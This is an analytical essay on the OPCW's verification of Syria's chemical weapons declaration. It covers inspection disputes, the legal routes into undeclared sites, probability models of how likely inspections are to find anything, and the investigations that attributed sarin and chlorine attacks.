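The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible, and Syria had no original documents about the experiment. Second-hand equipment is an ordinary source of contamination, but it explains traces inside a vessel better than traces in soil. The third explanation, a large spill of two nerve agents, is the hardest to believe because it came last, when it would have been the obvious first answer for anyone who knew about the spill.

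The details about al-Sayed rest on one journalist's account of a confidential document, but Üzümcü's public report of July 2016 supports the general picture. In it, he described new information that contradicted Syria's earlier accounts and called many of Syria's explanations for sample results scientifically or technically implausible. Most of the samples had revealed unexpected or undeclared chemicals. The Tower, also relaying *Foreign Policy*, gives the number of samples at that point as 122.

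### Agent in large containers

In late 2020 the team took samples from several large containers at a declared site. The samples contained a chemical warfare agent whose production Syria had not declared. The OPCW found Syria's explanations "not sufficient to explain the results", Nakamitsu said in 2021 (UN Geneva, 2021). The Secretariat opened a new outstanding issue.

The Daily Journal describes the agent as unadulterated. If it was, it was stronger evidence than the traces in the soil at al-Sayed, because contamination from dirty tyres or borrowed pipework could hardly explain unadulterated agent in a storage container.

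The team later found unexpected chemicals at a second declared site and gave Syria the results in October 2023. According to the Director-General's report of June 2024, attached to Guterres (2024), *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, the Secretariat asked Syria again on 11 June for a plausible, verifiable explanation. It set a deadline of 21 June and warned that a poor answer might lead to further outstanding issues. Syria replied on 21 June.

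By December 2024 the Secretariat had opened two more issues, bringing the total to 26. The new issues concerned possible full-scale development and production at two facilities that Syria had declared as never having operated. These were probably the same two sites, although the public reports do not identify them.

### The research centre

The Scientific Studies and Research Centre was a Syrian state body that worked on chemical weapons, among other things. Syria first declared parts of it under the Convention's articles on permitted chemical activities and protection against chemical weapons. In July 2016 Üzümcü concluded that there was enough scientific evidence for Syria to also declare all the relevant parts under Article III, which covers weapons programmes. Syria later added the centre to its declaration.

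In November 2016 the Council ordered inspections twice a year at two of the centre's sites, Barzah and Jamrayah. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* reports that inspectors carried out both rounds in 2017. At that pace they would have completed 16 rounds by the end of 2024, but the eleventh took place only in November 2024.

A sample from Barzah in November 2018 contained a chemical on the treaty's Schedule 2. al-bab identifies it as ethyl ethylphosphonate. The laboratories said it "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a Schedule 1 chemical, meaning the main substance left after water breaks down one of the most dangerous agents or precursors. In September 2022, inspectors at Barzah saw large quantities of a chemical with both civilian and military uses, and asked where it had come from and what it was for.

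The Director-General reported in June 2024 that Syria had supplied no new information that might resolve either question, and Nakamitsu said the same that December. The 2018 sample is fairly weak evidence by itself, since the chemical could have been a residue of work done before Syria joined the Convention. But Syria also had to declare past weapons development, so it would still have had to tell inspectors what that work was, and after six years it had not given them an adequate account.

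### Why the work stalled

The shortage of documents slowed the team from the start. A secret programme may keep few records, and war can destroy them, so missing paperwork was not strong evidence of concealment. It looks more suspicious now, because the Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that searchers found thousands of pages alongside the undeclared munitions discovered after Assad's fall. It is unclear whether these include the records the team had requested.

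Syria and the inspectors also disagreed over conduct during visits. Reuters reported that in the spring of 2015 a Syrian general took inspectors to a warehouse outside Damascus and kept them waiting in their car for about an hour. The warehouse was empty when they got in. Syria said it had been getting permission for them to enter, while the inspectors suspected that somebody had been clearing the building. They found no trace of banned chemicals, so neither side could prove its version.

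The team had completed twelve visits by November 2015. In July 2016, Üzümcü warned that continuing in the same way was unlikely to produce results unless Syria changed its approach. Sources told Reuters in 2017 that the team had "effectively given up". It had not, but the 24th round of consultations did not take place until February 2021.

The 25th round, planned for May 2021, then ran into a dispute over visas. Syria refused to admit the team's lead technical expert and made financial and other demands, which the Secretariat considered contrary to Syria's obligations. Sending somebody else would have let Syria choose who questioned it. In May 2022 the Secretariat proposed that Syria deal with some issues in writing instead. Syria agreed, and that September it received a list of the missing documents and declarations. A year later it had submitted none that could help close an issue.

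A smaller team visited in January and April 2023 but could not hold technical consultations. Officials from both sides met in Beirut in June to discuss restarting the consultations. By late September, more than two and a half years after the 24th round, Syria had still not agreed unconditionally to a 25th.

Consultations resumed after that. During the 27th round, in May 2024, the team visited three sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people. In the 28th round, that September, Syria handed over more than 1,000 pages of information. On 1 November the team asked Syria to identify which parts were relevant to its explanations. Nakamitsu reported on 5 December that Syria had not answered. Assad's government fell three days later.

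### Russia's charge against the Secretariat

At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Russia's representative said that the OPCW could have settled the declaration much earlier if the Secretariat had acted in good faith. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), he accused the Secretariat of more than ten years of "politicisation" and of artificially dragging out the process to keep up pressure.

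Some features of the assessment support this complaint. The list of questions grew as inspectors learned more, so Syria could answer one and then face two new ones. The Secretariat also decided for itself when an explanation was good enough. A state that had destroyed its bombs but lost the records might never have satisfied it.

The Secretariat set out its side most fully in the 2023 review. It wrote that the team had presented its methods and criteria to Syria at the outset, that Syrian officials had witnessed all its work, and that the results had depended on how far Syria engaged. It blamed the long break in consultations on Syria's visa refusal and other demands. At the 2026 meeting, Nakamitsu spoke before the Russian representative and reaffirmed the UN's support for the OPCW's impartiality and independence.

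The Secretariat has also faced the opposite criticism. Angela Kane, who held Nakamitsu's post until June 2015, told Reuters that Üzümcü should have put more pressure on Syria and done more to support his inspectors. He answered that enforcing the treaties was outside his role. Even after describing the missing bombs, he said he could not conclude that Syria had violated the Convention or run a clandestine programme after joining. His caution suggests that he was not leading a campaign against Syria.

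Russia's charge is also hard to reconcile with what Syria admitted. Assad's government corrected its declaration 17 times, and in June 2026 its successor declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and more empty munitions. The Secretariat was right that the declaration was incomplete, though it may have been slow or too demanding on particular issues. The timing of progress is further evidence against the charge. The number of resolved issues stayed at four from the end of 2021 to September 2023, while Syria was blocking full consultations, then rose to seven within about a year.

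## Getting into undeclared sites, and the odds of finding anything

The Declaration Assessment Team spent a decade questioning Syria about its declaration. If Syria had left a depot out, inspectors had to search for it on the ground. They had two legal routes into an undeclared site. One was a challenge inspection, which any member of the Convention can request against any other. The other was a clause in the Executive Council's September 2013 decision that applied only to Syria.

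### Challenge inspections

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member state to request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. The inspectors cannot start one themselves. The requesting state must explain which breach it suspects and supply "all appropriate information" to support its suspicion. It may propose an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

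An inspection request does not need the Executive Council's approval. The Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours, by a vote of three quarters of all its members (31 of 41), and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither of the two states involved may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if the Council is divided, whereas on most matters a divided Council protects the suspected state.

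China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it requests a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, and it has the better reading. Article IX says that states "should, whenever possible" consult first, "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. An earlier draft said "shall", but the negotiators softened it, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), in which an American law student argues in detail for requesting one.

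*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the timetable. The timetable starts when the team lands at the agreed point of entry, usually an international airport.

| Latest time | What must happen at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The Director-General tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
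| 24 hours | Talks at the airport about the site's boundary end |
| 36 hours | The state has taken the team to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The state gives the team access inside |

A state could keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to five days after learning which site they wanted to inspect. At a declared weapons depot, the limit is about 27 hours after the inspectors land, so the longest delays apply to the places they know least about. Once inside an undeclared site, inspectors have at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

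Greengarden expected Syria to respond to a request by proposing a much narrower boundary. The annex forbids this, because any alternative must include the whole requested area. A state could still propose a larger area, and he rightly warns that this might make it hard for inspectors to find what they are looking for.

He also argues that monitoring exits would have kept Assad from moving weapons out undetected. That seems too confident. The state can have a full day's warning before it has to start logging exits, and it may keep that log itself until the team arrives. Inspectors can then check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or their personal cars.

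Inside the boundary, managed access rules let a state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only individual inspectors to certain rooms. It must still allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, and if it withholds something, it must find another way to address the suspicion. The state may also limit laboratory analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products, which would have mattered a great deal in Syria because it would leave out chlorine.

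### The clause written for Syria

The Council's 2013 decision was blunter, obliging Syria in paragraph 1(e) to give OPCW personnel "the immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" in the country. Paragraph 2(d) required the Secretariat to inspect, as soon as possible, any other site that a member state identified as part of the chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General deemed a visit unwarranted or the states concerned resolved the matter through consultations. Resolution 2118 made the decision binding on Syria.

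Paragraph 1(e) gave the inspectors a right of access to sites even if no government had named them, and paragraph 2(d) required the inspectors to visit any site a government had named. Neither paragraph mentions managed access, a Council vote or talks about boundaries. Paragraph 2(d) also doesn't specify what evidence a government must provide when naming a site, although the Director-General would presumably want some.

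The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* (2013) said that paragraph 2(d) strongly resembled a challenge inspection, though it didn't use the name. It said the Director-General's power to reject a claim would keep inspectors from being sent on "fool's errands". It also contrasted the clause with challenge inspections, each of which it said needed its own Council decision, but this overstates the Council's role under Article IX. The Syrian clause's actual advantage was speed. On paper, it also gave inspectors about as much access as they could have asked for.

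### How far anyone used these powers

No government requested a challenge inspection in Syria while the Assad government's declaration was in dispute. When Greengarden wrote, no member had requested one anywhere, although the OPCW had carried out about 6,600 routine inspections by October 2017. It is unclear from public accounts whether any government formally named a site under paragraph 2(d).

Inspectors did get into some suspected sites. In May 2014 a small team entered a closely guarded laboratory in Damascus that Western governments had long suspected of weapons work. Syrian scientists showed the team test tubes and Bunsen burners and gave a PowerPoint presentation on medical and agricultural research. The inspectors suspected a ruse. The Wall Street Journal reporters Entous and Bendavid, who interviewed many of those involved, found that the government largely controlled where inspectors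 went and what they saw, which they attributed in large part to the ground rules under which the inspectors had entered the country. After Assad fell, the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

The research centre at Barzah shows how a right of access could weaken in practice. The Council's order of November 2016 required unfettered access to every building and room there. On 19 January 2017 the Secretariat told Syria that a team would inspect the centre on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and did not let the inspectors in until 25 February. They did not inspect every area on that visit, and the Director-General's report gave no reason.

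The 2017 inspections found no listed chemicals at Barzah and nothing inconsistent with the Convention. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah and two sites near Homs. About 76 missiles hit Barzah alone. The sample that Syria failed to explain came from a later visit, in November 2018. The 2017 results were consistent with a laboratory that had nothing to hide, but also with one that had used five weeks' notice to remove evidence.

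Greengarden quotes the disarmament expert Paul Walker, who asked why governments with enough intelligence to bomb these sites had not first requested an inspection. The question is fair, because those governments knew where the sites were and could have told inspectors.

### Why governments held back

A state requesting an inspection must give the site's coordinates and explain why it suspects that particular building, and the Director-General passes the request to the state under suspicion. Syria might have worked out from the details who had talked or which communications a foreign service was intercepting. The United States had faced a similar choice in 2000, when it publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons expert, suggested that the United States may have been reluctant to reveal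 its intelligence.

Greengarden replies that thousands of videos from Syria made secret sources unnecessary. The videos were good evidence that somebody had used chemical weapons, but a request for a challenge inspection has to be about what is inside a particular laboratory or bunker, and the videos could not show that.

Security was an obstacle in some areas. In May 2014 unknown attackers bombed an OPCW convoy on its way to Kafr Zita, a rebel-held town, and a rebel group briefly detained the inspectors. The OPCW then abandoned its plans for inspections in opposition territory. Danger explains less well why inspectors did not visit sites under firm government control, where Syria could supply an escort. However, some people involved in the missions feared that the government might arrange an accident.

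The United States said that the aircraft behind a nerve-agent attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017 had flown from Shayrat, a government air base, and it fired 59 missiles at the base. On 11 April Syria invited the OPCW to inspect the town and the base. No inspectors had gone to the base by late June, when the United States reported signs of preparations there for another attack.

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, asked officials and experts why. Several sources said the OPCW considered the base irrelevant to its investigation, which was meant to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. Others worried about visiting the government's site when the rebel-held town was too dangerous to reach. John Hart, a chemical weapons specialist at SIPRI, suspected that at Shayrat "there will be nothing chemical weapon-related to find". Syria would probably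 have kept its chemicals elsewhere and brought them in only for an attack. The experts expected Assad's allies to present an empty hangar as proof of his innocence.

An invitation from the suspected state is weak evidence, since a government that knows a site is clean loses nothing by opening it. But the refusal to go let Russia and Syria complain, with some justification, that their accusers did not want the base inspected.

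Russia and Iran proposed a new investigation that would have required a visit to Shayrat and added Russian and other members to the teams. The Council rejected the plan on 20 April by 21 votes to six. Western diplomats saw the proposal as an attempt to derail the existing investigation.

The vote looked much easier for a Western challenge inspection. Eleven Council members could have prevented the others from blocking it, and Greengarden counted twelve that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the 2018 air strikes. The greater political risk came after the inspection, when the Council would have reviewed the inspectors' report, asked whether the requesting state had abused its right, and possibly considered charging it some of the cost. Syria could also have requested an inspection in return. Greengarden suggests several governments could have reduced the political risk by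 making a joint request.

Another reason for restraint, American officials told Entous and Bendavid, was the fear that demanding more access in 2013 and 2014 might end Syria's cooperation while it still held the chemicals it had declared. This was a serious reason until the last of those chemicals left the country in June 2014, but it explains much less of the restraint over the following ten years. The fear of finding nothing probably explains that period better than any shortage of legal powers, and it is possible to work out how reasonable that fear was.

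### What a clean declared site can prove

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a state is hiding weapons somewhere off its list. Inspectors then visit a declared depot, and the contents match the declaration. The observer should update the odds like this:

New odds of hiding = old odds × (chance of a pass if the state is hiding something ÷ chance of a pass if it isn't)

A state that cheats carefully keeps its declared sites in order, so a clean inspection there does not change the odds that it has a secret depot elsewhere. If those odds start even, and a declared site passes 95 per cent of the time whether or not a secret depot exists, the odds after one pass are 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.95) = 1. They are still even if all 23 of Syria's declared sites pass.

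The assumption of equal pass rates suits a check of quantities and labels. It is too strict for chemical sampling, which found undeclared agents at declared sites in Syria. Suppose an honest state's sites pass 95 per cent of the time and a cheating state's pass only 80 per cent of the time. One pass then lowers the probability that a state is hiding something from 50 to about 46 per cent, while one failure raises it to 80 per cent. Sampling at declared sites is therefore much better at exposing an incomplete declaration than at confirming a complete one.

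### Searching a hundred suspected sites

Visits to undeclared sites can do better, but only if inspectors make many of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 of 100 suspected sites hold something. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise one of the 4 when they visit it.

With 10 visits, 90 sites go unvisited. The chance that the first real site is among those 90 is 90/100. If it is, the chance for the second is 89/99, then 88/98 and 87/97 for the others. Multiplying the four fractions gives 0.65, so the inspectors have a 65 per cent chance of missing everything and a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one real site. The general formula is:

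P(at least one find) = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

N is the number of suspected sites, k is the number that hold something, and n is the number visited. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Real inspectors can also visit the right place and miss what is there, because somebody has hidden it behind a wall or moved it the night before. If d is the chance that a visit to a real site succeeds, a close approximation is:

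P(at least one find) ≈ 1 − (1 − d × n/N)^k

The table gives the exact results for perfect visits and for visits that succeed half the time.

| Sites visited | Every visit to a real site succeeds | Half of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 19% |
| 20 | 60% | 35% |
| 50 | 94% | 69% |
| 100 | 100% | 94% |

Twenty inspections in a country at war would be a major operation, and on the less optimistic assumption there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them found anything. Governments were right to expect that one or two visits would probably find nothing.

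They had less reason to fear what an empty visit would prove. Suppose an observer again starts at 50 per cent, this time on whether there are four hidden sites rather than none. One fruitless visit to a randomly chosen site, with an even chance of success if the site is real, lowers that figure by only about half a percentage point. Twenty fruitless visits lower it to about 40 per cent. Anyone who claimed that an empty hangar at Shayrat cleared Assad would have been badly wrong, though the claim might still have worked at the Security Council. Greengarden points out that the Convention sets no limit on repeat requests, so one failure need not end the search.

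### How intelligence and concealment change the odds

Good intelligence helps far more than extra visits. Suppose inspectors use informants and satellite images to narrow the 100 sites to 20, including 3 of the 4 real ones. If every visit to a real site succeeds, ten random visits among those 20 have an 89 per cent chance of finding something, compared with 35 per cent for ten visits across the whole list. If only half of the visits to real sites succeed, the chances are 59 and 19 per cent.

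Governments held much of this information but were reluctant to share it. Ynet's *Concerns continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* reports that government intelligence did contribute to the OPCW's later list of more than 100 suspected locations, along with material from outside researchers and non-profit organisations.

Advance warning lowers the odds. If the state has time to empty most sites before inspectors arrive, and a visit to a real site succeeds only one time in ten, 20 random visits have about an 8 per cent chance of finding anything. Five weeks is plenty of time to move a few dozen bombs, and even the five days possible under a challenge inspection might be enough.

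Removing chemical traces from a site is harder than moving the weapons. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it can react with wood, concrete and soil to leave compounds that chemists can detect later. Inspectors might therefore find traces in a bunker where soldiers had filled munitions, but might not if it had only stored sealed ones. Moving weapons also requires trucks, which a satellite or an informant may notice on the road.

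The formula assumes that weapons stay where they are. A state that can move its stock into buildings inspectors have just cleared could in principle avoid detection even if they visited every site on the list. The formula also assumes that all the real sites are on the list, which is doubtful for Syria. After the 2018 strikes, American officials believed that Assad's remaining chemicals were widely scattered, some of them in schools and apartment buildings. If two of the four real sites are missing from the list of 100, the chance that 20 perfect visits will find anything falls from 60 to 36 per cent.

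## Using investigations of attacks to test the declaration

Inspectors looking for a hidden depot have to guess where it is, but after a chemical attack, pieces of a weapon that has already left storage remain where it landed, in a field or on a roof. If Syria had declared all its sarin ingredients, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, its air force should have had no sarin to drop in 2017.

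Three bodies investigated attacks in Syria after it joined the Convention. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission examined whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism worked from 2015 to 2017 to identify who had used them, and the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team took over that task under a 2018 decision. Although none of these bodies was responsible for checking Syria's declaration, their findings help test it, much more for sarin than for chlorine.

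### The Fact-Finding Mission

OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü announced the Fact-Finding Mission on 29 April 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks on opposition-held towns, and Syria agreed to it. Its mandate covered only whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, so it could report that witnesses had heard a helicopter shortly before a cylinder landed, but not whose helicopter it was.

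After the attack on its convoy that May, the mission studied opposition areas mostly from a distance. It interviewed survivors and medical staff elsewhere, compared the symptoms they described with those that particular chemicals cause, and examined videos of the scene. OPCW-approved laboratories analysed the samples. The mission did not have complete and immediate access to Ltamenah, a village north-west of Hama, and noted in its report on an attack there (OPCW, 2017) that such access gives investigators their best chance of collecting evidence.

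Other people therefore had to collect many of the samples, and investigators had to reconstruct each item's chain of custody (who had held it and when). One soil sample from a crater at Ltamenah reached the mission four and a half months after collection, and a bomb fragment from the same crater took nearly eleven months. Investigators later covered these gaps with videos from the time, whose location a specialist institute confirmed, and interviews with people who had handled the items. This approach was reasonable, but it provides weaker assurance than having an inspector seal the samples at the crater.

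Many allegations never led to a finding. In a summary of its work in 2016, the mission described 15 interviews, 13 of them by remote audio link, about six alleged incidents, and said that the accounts still needed corroboration (OPCW, 2016).

### Naming the attackers

The UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015. Its mandate was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks (United Nations, 2016). The Mechanism started with nine cases. It named a party only if its leadership panel judged that there was "sufficient information", and it sent the most important material to four forensic and defence institutes for further analysis.

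Four of the nine cases passed this test. According to United Nations (2016), the Mechanism's fourth report, an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 11 April 2014 and two at al-Tamanah that spring did not pass. In 2017 the Mechanism attributed two more attacks, at Khan Sheikhoun and Umm Hawsh. According to Hart in SIPRI's review of the year, its mandate expired that November because the Security Council could not agree on terms for an extension, and Russia vetoed the attempts.

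Members of the Convention revived the work themselves in June 2018, when a special session of the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the attackers in cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use, or likely use, and the Mechanism had not reported. The Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. Its first report, OPCW (2020), explains that the team cannot compel anybody to hand over evidence, convict anybody of a crime or rule that a state has broken the Convention. Only the OPCW's member states and the UN can make that ruling.

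The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe something, based on a sufficient and reliable body of information. This is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts normally require. Most international commissions of inquiry use the same standard as the team, since they too lack the power to search buildings or summon witnesses.

For each attack, the team writes down several explanations, including one in which rebels staged the scene, and tests them against the evidence. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), investigates a single cylinder that fell at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team assessed 53 witness statements, 13 samples and more than 15,600 files. It also hired nine outside specialists, one of whom simulated over 40,000 trajectories to work out how the cylinder could have landed as it did. Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria.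 The new government admitted it in 2025 and handed over documents, but security and logistical problems still kept it from reaching Kafr Zeita.

These investigations share two weaknesses. SIPRI notes that the mission and the Mechanism both relied to some degree on open-source reporting, and in a civil war much of that comes from people who support one side. To address this, the team checks where and when each video was filmed. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the team provides only a partly independent check on whether an attack took place, because it and the mission both belong to the Secretariat and it starts from the mission's findings. For Kafr Zeita, however, the team chose specialists who had never worked on the case.

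### The attributed attacks

By January 2026, the Mechanism and the team had attributed 13 attacks between them. In the table, "Mechanism" and "Team" show which of them named the party responsible.

| Place | Date | Chemical | Party held responsible | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism, August 2016 |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism, August 2016 |
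| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism, October 2016 |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Mechanism, August 2016 |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Team, February 2024 |
| Umm Hawsh | 16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Mechanism, October 2017 |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Team, January 2026 |
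| Ltamenah | 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | Team, April 2020 |
| Ltamenah | 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Team, April 2020 |
| Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | Team, April 2020 |
| Khan Sheikhoun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin, or something very like it | Syrian government | Mechanism, October 2017 |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Team, April 2021 |
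| Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government | Team, January 2023 |

All ten government attacks came after Syria had joined the Convention. Seven involved chlorine and three sarin.

United Nations (2016), a record of the Security Council's discussion, notes the Mechanism's finding that only the Islamic State could have carried out the mustard attack on Marea in August 2015. The mustard would count against Syria's declaration only if the group had looted it from a government store.

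### Why other counts are so much higher

Researchers outside the OPCW have counted far more attacks. The UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria attributed 33 to the government. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, confirmed at least 85 and held the government responsible for most of them. The largest count comes from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin.

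| Who counted | Period | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and Team | April 2014 to April 2018 | 13, of which 10 by the government |
| UN commission of inquiry | 2013 to September 2018 | 33 by the government |
| Human Rights Watch | August 2013 to February 2018 | At least 85, most by the government |
| Global Public Policy Institute | December 2012 to January 2019 | At least 336, 98 per cent by the government |

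The dates of the attacks explain little of the gap. The institute placed almost 90 per cent of the 336 attacks it counted, or about 300, after Ghouta, when Syria was joining the Convention or already belonged to it.

Most of the difference comes from how the official process works. An attack enters the official list only if the Fact-Finding Mission investigates it and finds that chemical weapons were likely used, one of the other two bodies then takes it up, and that body finds enough evidence to identify who was responsible. Attacks drop out at every stage. The six incidents that the mission could not yet corroborate in 2016 did not get past the first stage. The April 2014 attack on Kafr Zeita, which by some accounts affected about a hundred people, reached the last stage, but there was not enough evidence to identify the perpetrator.

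In choosing cases, the team also looked for severe incidents with plenty of reliable information and considered which chemical was involved. The official list therefore covers the best-documented attacks and does not show how many there were. It is also not final. The Director-General wrote in the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (March 2026) that the Secretariat still had to report on a further 16 incidents.

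An outside researcher can count an attack based on a few consistent witness accounts and a video. Some of the 336 are probably wrong, but the official bodies left most of them uninvestigated rather than rejecting them.

For judging the declaration, the number of attacks matters less than the chemical used. A single sarin attack by the air force is enough to show that Syria still had sarin. The institute found chlorine in about nine out of ten attacks, and inspectors can learn much less from those about what Syria had hidden in 2013.

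### Sarin and the missing stock

Sarin contains impurities from its raw materials and by-products that depend on how it was made. Some of these compounds can remain in the soil after the sarin has begun to break down. Chemists call them a profile, and can compare the profile of a sample from a crater with the one they would expect from a known process, or with that of material whose origin they know.

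The OPCW was well placed to use investigations of attacks to test Syria's declaration, because it had supervised the destruction of the declared stockpile. It had also kept samples taken aboard the *Cape Ray* in 2014, which presumably helped. The accurate part of the declaration therefore gave chemists some of what they needed to show that the declaration was incomplete.

The earliest sarin attack after Syria's accession that the Fact-Finding Mission established took place in farmland south of Ltamenah at about six in the morning on 24 March 2017. It affected at least 16 people. Flight data showed that a Syrian Su-22, a ground-attack jet, had taken off from Shayrat air base before the attack, and only the Syrian air force flew that type of aircraft in the area. Laboratories found sarin on a metal fragment and in soil from the crater, and related chemicals 50 and 100 metres away.

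The team compared these results with Syria's programme and concluded that the profile "strongly correlates" with sarin made using the routes, precursors and raw materials that Syria had used. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* also describes a key chemical component that linked the sarin at Ltamenah to the government's. The attack of 30 March, which affected at least 60 people, involved the same type of aircraft, base and bomb.

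The attack on Khan Sheikhoun came five days later. The Mechanism's report on it went to the Security Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017). According to SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons*, the head of the Mechanism admitted when presenting the findings that investigators could not be certain which base the aircraft had left or even what type it was. He was more definite about the sarin, saying that chemical markers showed it was very likely made from the same precursor as Syria's original stockpile.

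The Mechanism tied the sarin to Syria's old stock of an ingredient, while the team tied it to Syria's method of making sarin. The team's finding allows for the possibility that the same specialists made a new batch the same way after 2014.

The odds formula for inspections helps to show which questions a chemical match can help answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds that a sample came from Syria's programme. The markers would appear 95 per cent of the time if it did and 5 per cent of the time if it came from somewhere else. A match changes the odds to 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 19 to 1. The observer may also want to know whether Syria had kept the material since before 2013 or made it later. If both would produce the markers 95 per cent of the time, the match does not change the odds between them.

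Other evidence is needed to tell old stock from new production, and it points more towards old stock. Syria had disabled its declared production equipment by the end of October 2013, so a new batch would have required an undeclared plant. Inspectors also could not account for hundreds of tonnes of agents and precursors that Syria said it had used up before joining the Convention. The team received information that Syria was storing sarin precursors at Him Shinshar, in Homs province, in March 2017, and chemical weapons at Shayrat. It did not publish its sources, so outsiders can treat this information only as a lead. If it is correct, an early inspection at Shayrat might have been more useful than some experts assumed.

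If Syria hid ingredients or plants, or acquired new ones later, its declaration was false or out of date, because it had to declare all of these. Someone could instead have diverted material from the declared stockpile on its way out of the country, but the matching records at the depots, ports and destruction plants make that unlikely.

The fragment from Ltamenah provided evidence about Syria's bombs that chemical analysis could not. Munitions specialists judged it likely to be part of the nose of an M4000, a Syrian aerial bomb designed for chemical agents. Syria had claimed to have converted and used all 2,000 of its chemical bombs before it joined the Convention, yet this apparent piece of one turned up with sarin on it three and a half years later. In 2026, inspectors found undeclared munitions of matching types.

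The team made the identification carefully, but it was not certain. The team set aside a second fragment because its measurements were a poor match for Syria's chemical bombs and the team could not fully trace who had held it. Specialists saw only a "realistic possibility" that another fragment, from a bomb's nose cone, came from an M4000, although a second institute thought it belonged to the same bomb as the main fragment.

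The team considered whether rebels could have staged the attack. It looked at reports that armed groups had brought sarin from Libya and asked Syria for supporting evidence, but received none. It conceded that someone with the right amount of explosive and a knowledge of the soil could have produced a similar crater. But that person would also have needed sarin with a Syrian profile and part of a Syrian chemical bomb, and would have had to arrange the scene while a Syrian jet was attacking the village.

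A better complaint is that the public can see only the conclusion and cannot check the chemistry, because the OPCW classified the annex that contains it. However, every member of the Convention, including Russia, can read the annex.

The sarin attacks cannot show how much Syria had kept. The amount in the three bombs was tiny compared with the declared stockpile, and filling them could have used up a small reserve or taken only part of a large one.

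### How chlorine escapes an inventory

Stamps on the cylinder that fell on Kafr Zeita show that it was made in 2001 to hold pressurised chlorine. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded that it had been used as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). Four years later, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it, injuring 35 people whom the team could name.

When Syria wrote its declaration in October 2013, the cylinder used in the attack may have been legally kept at a waterworks. It may have been set aside as a weapon only days before the attack. Syria had to declare it from that moment, but by the next weekly or monthly stocktaking it would already have been used, leaving only scrap in a valley.

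The stamps on the cylinder do not help establish what its owner intended. In a correction to the team's report (OPCW, 2026), the Secretariat pointed out that industrial gas cylinders are meant for multiple uses.

Counting all the chlorine in the country would not have solved the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Syria's waterworks used 5,000 cylinders a year and that their records were accurate to within 2 per cent. The air force could have taken 100 cylinders a year without leaving a noticeable gap. The Global Public Policy Institute's figures imply roughly 50 chlorine attacks a year, so 100 cylinders would have been enough for two per attack.

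A chlorine attack is certainly a breach, as The Algemeiner's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb on Town* notes in its account of the team's finding about Saraqib. But it does not prove that the state's original inventory was incomplete, because the state could have bought the chlorine afterwards. Sarin, unlike chlorine, has no civilian source such as a waterworks.

The equipment around the cylinder is stronger evidence of a chemical weapon than the gas, because waterworks use chlorine but have no use for a frame made to deliver it from the air. At Kafr Zeita, the cylinder sat in an improvised metal frame with fins, a design the team had not seen in any earlier attack. Investigators later found substantially the same design at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. Syria should have declared any such frames it kept, even empty ones.

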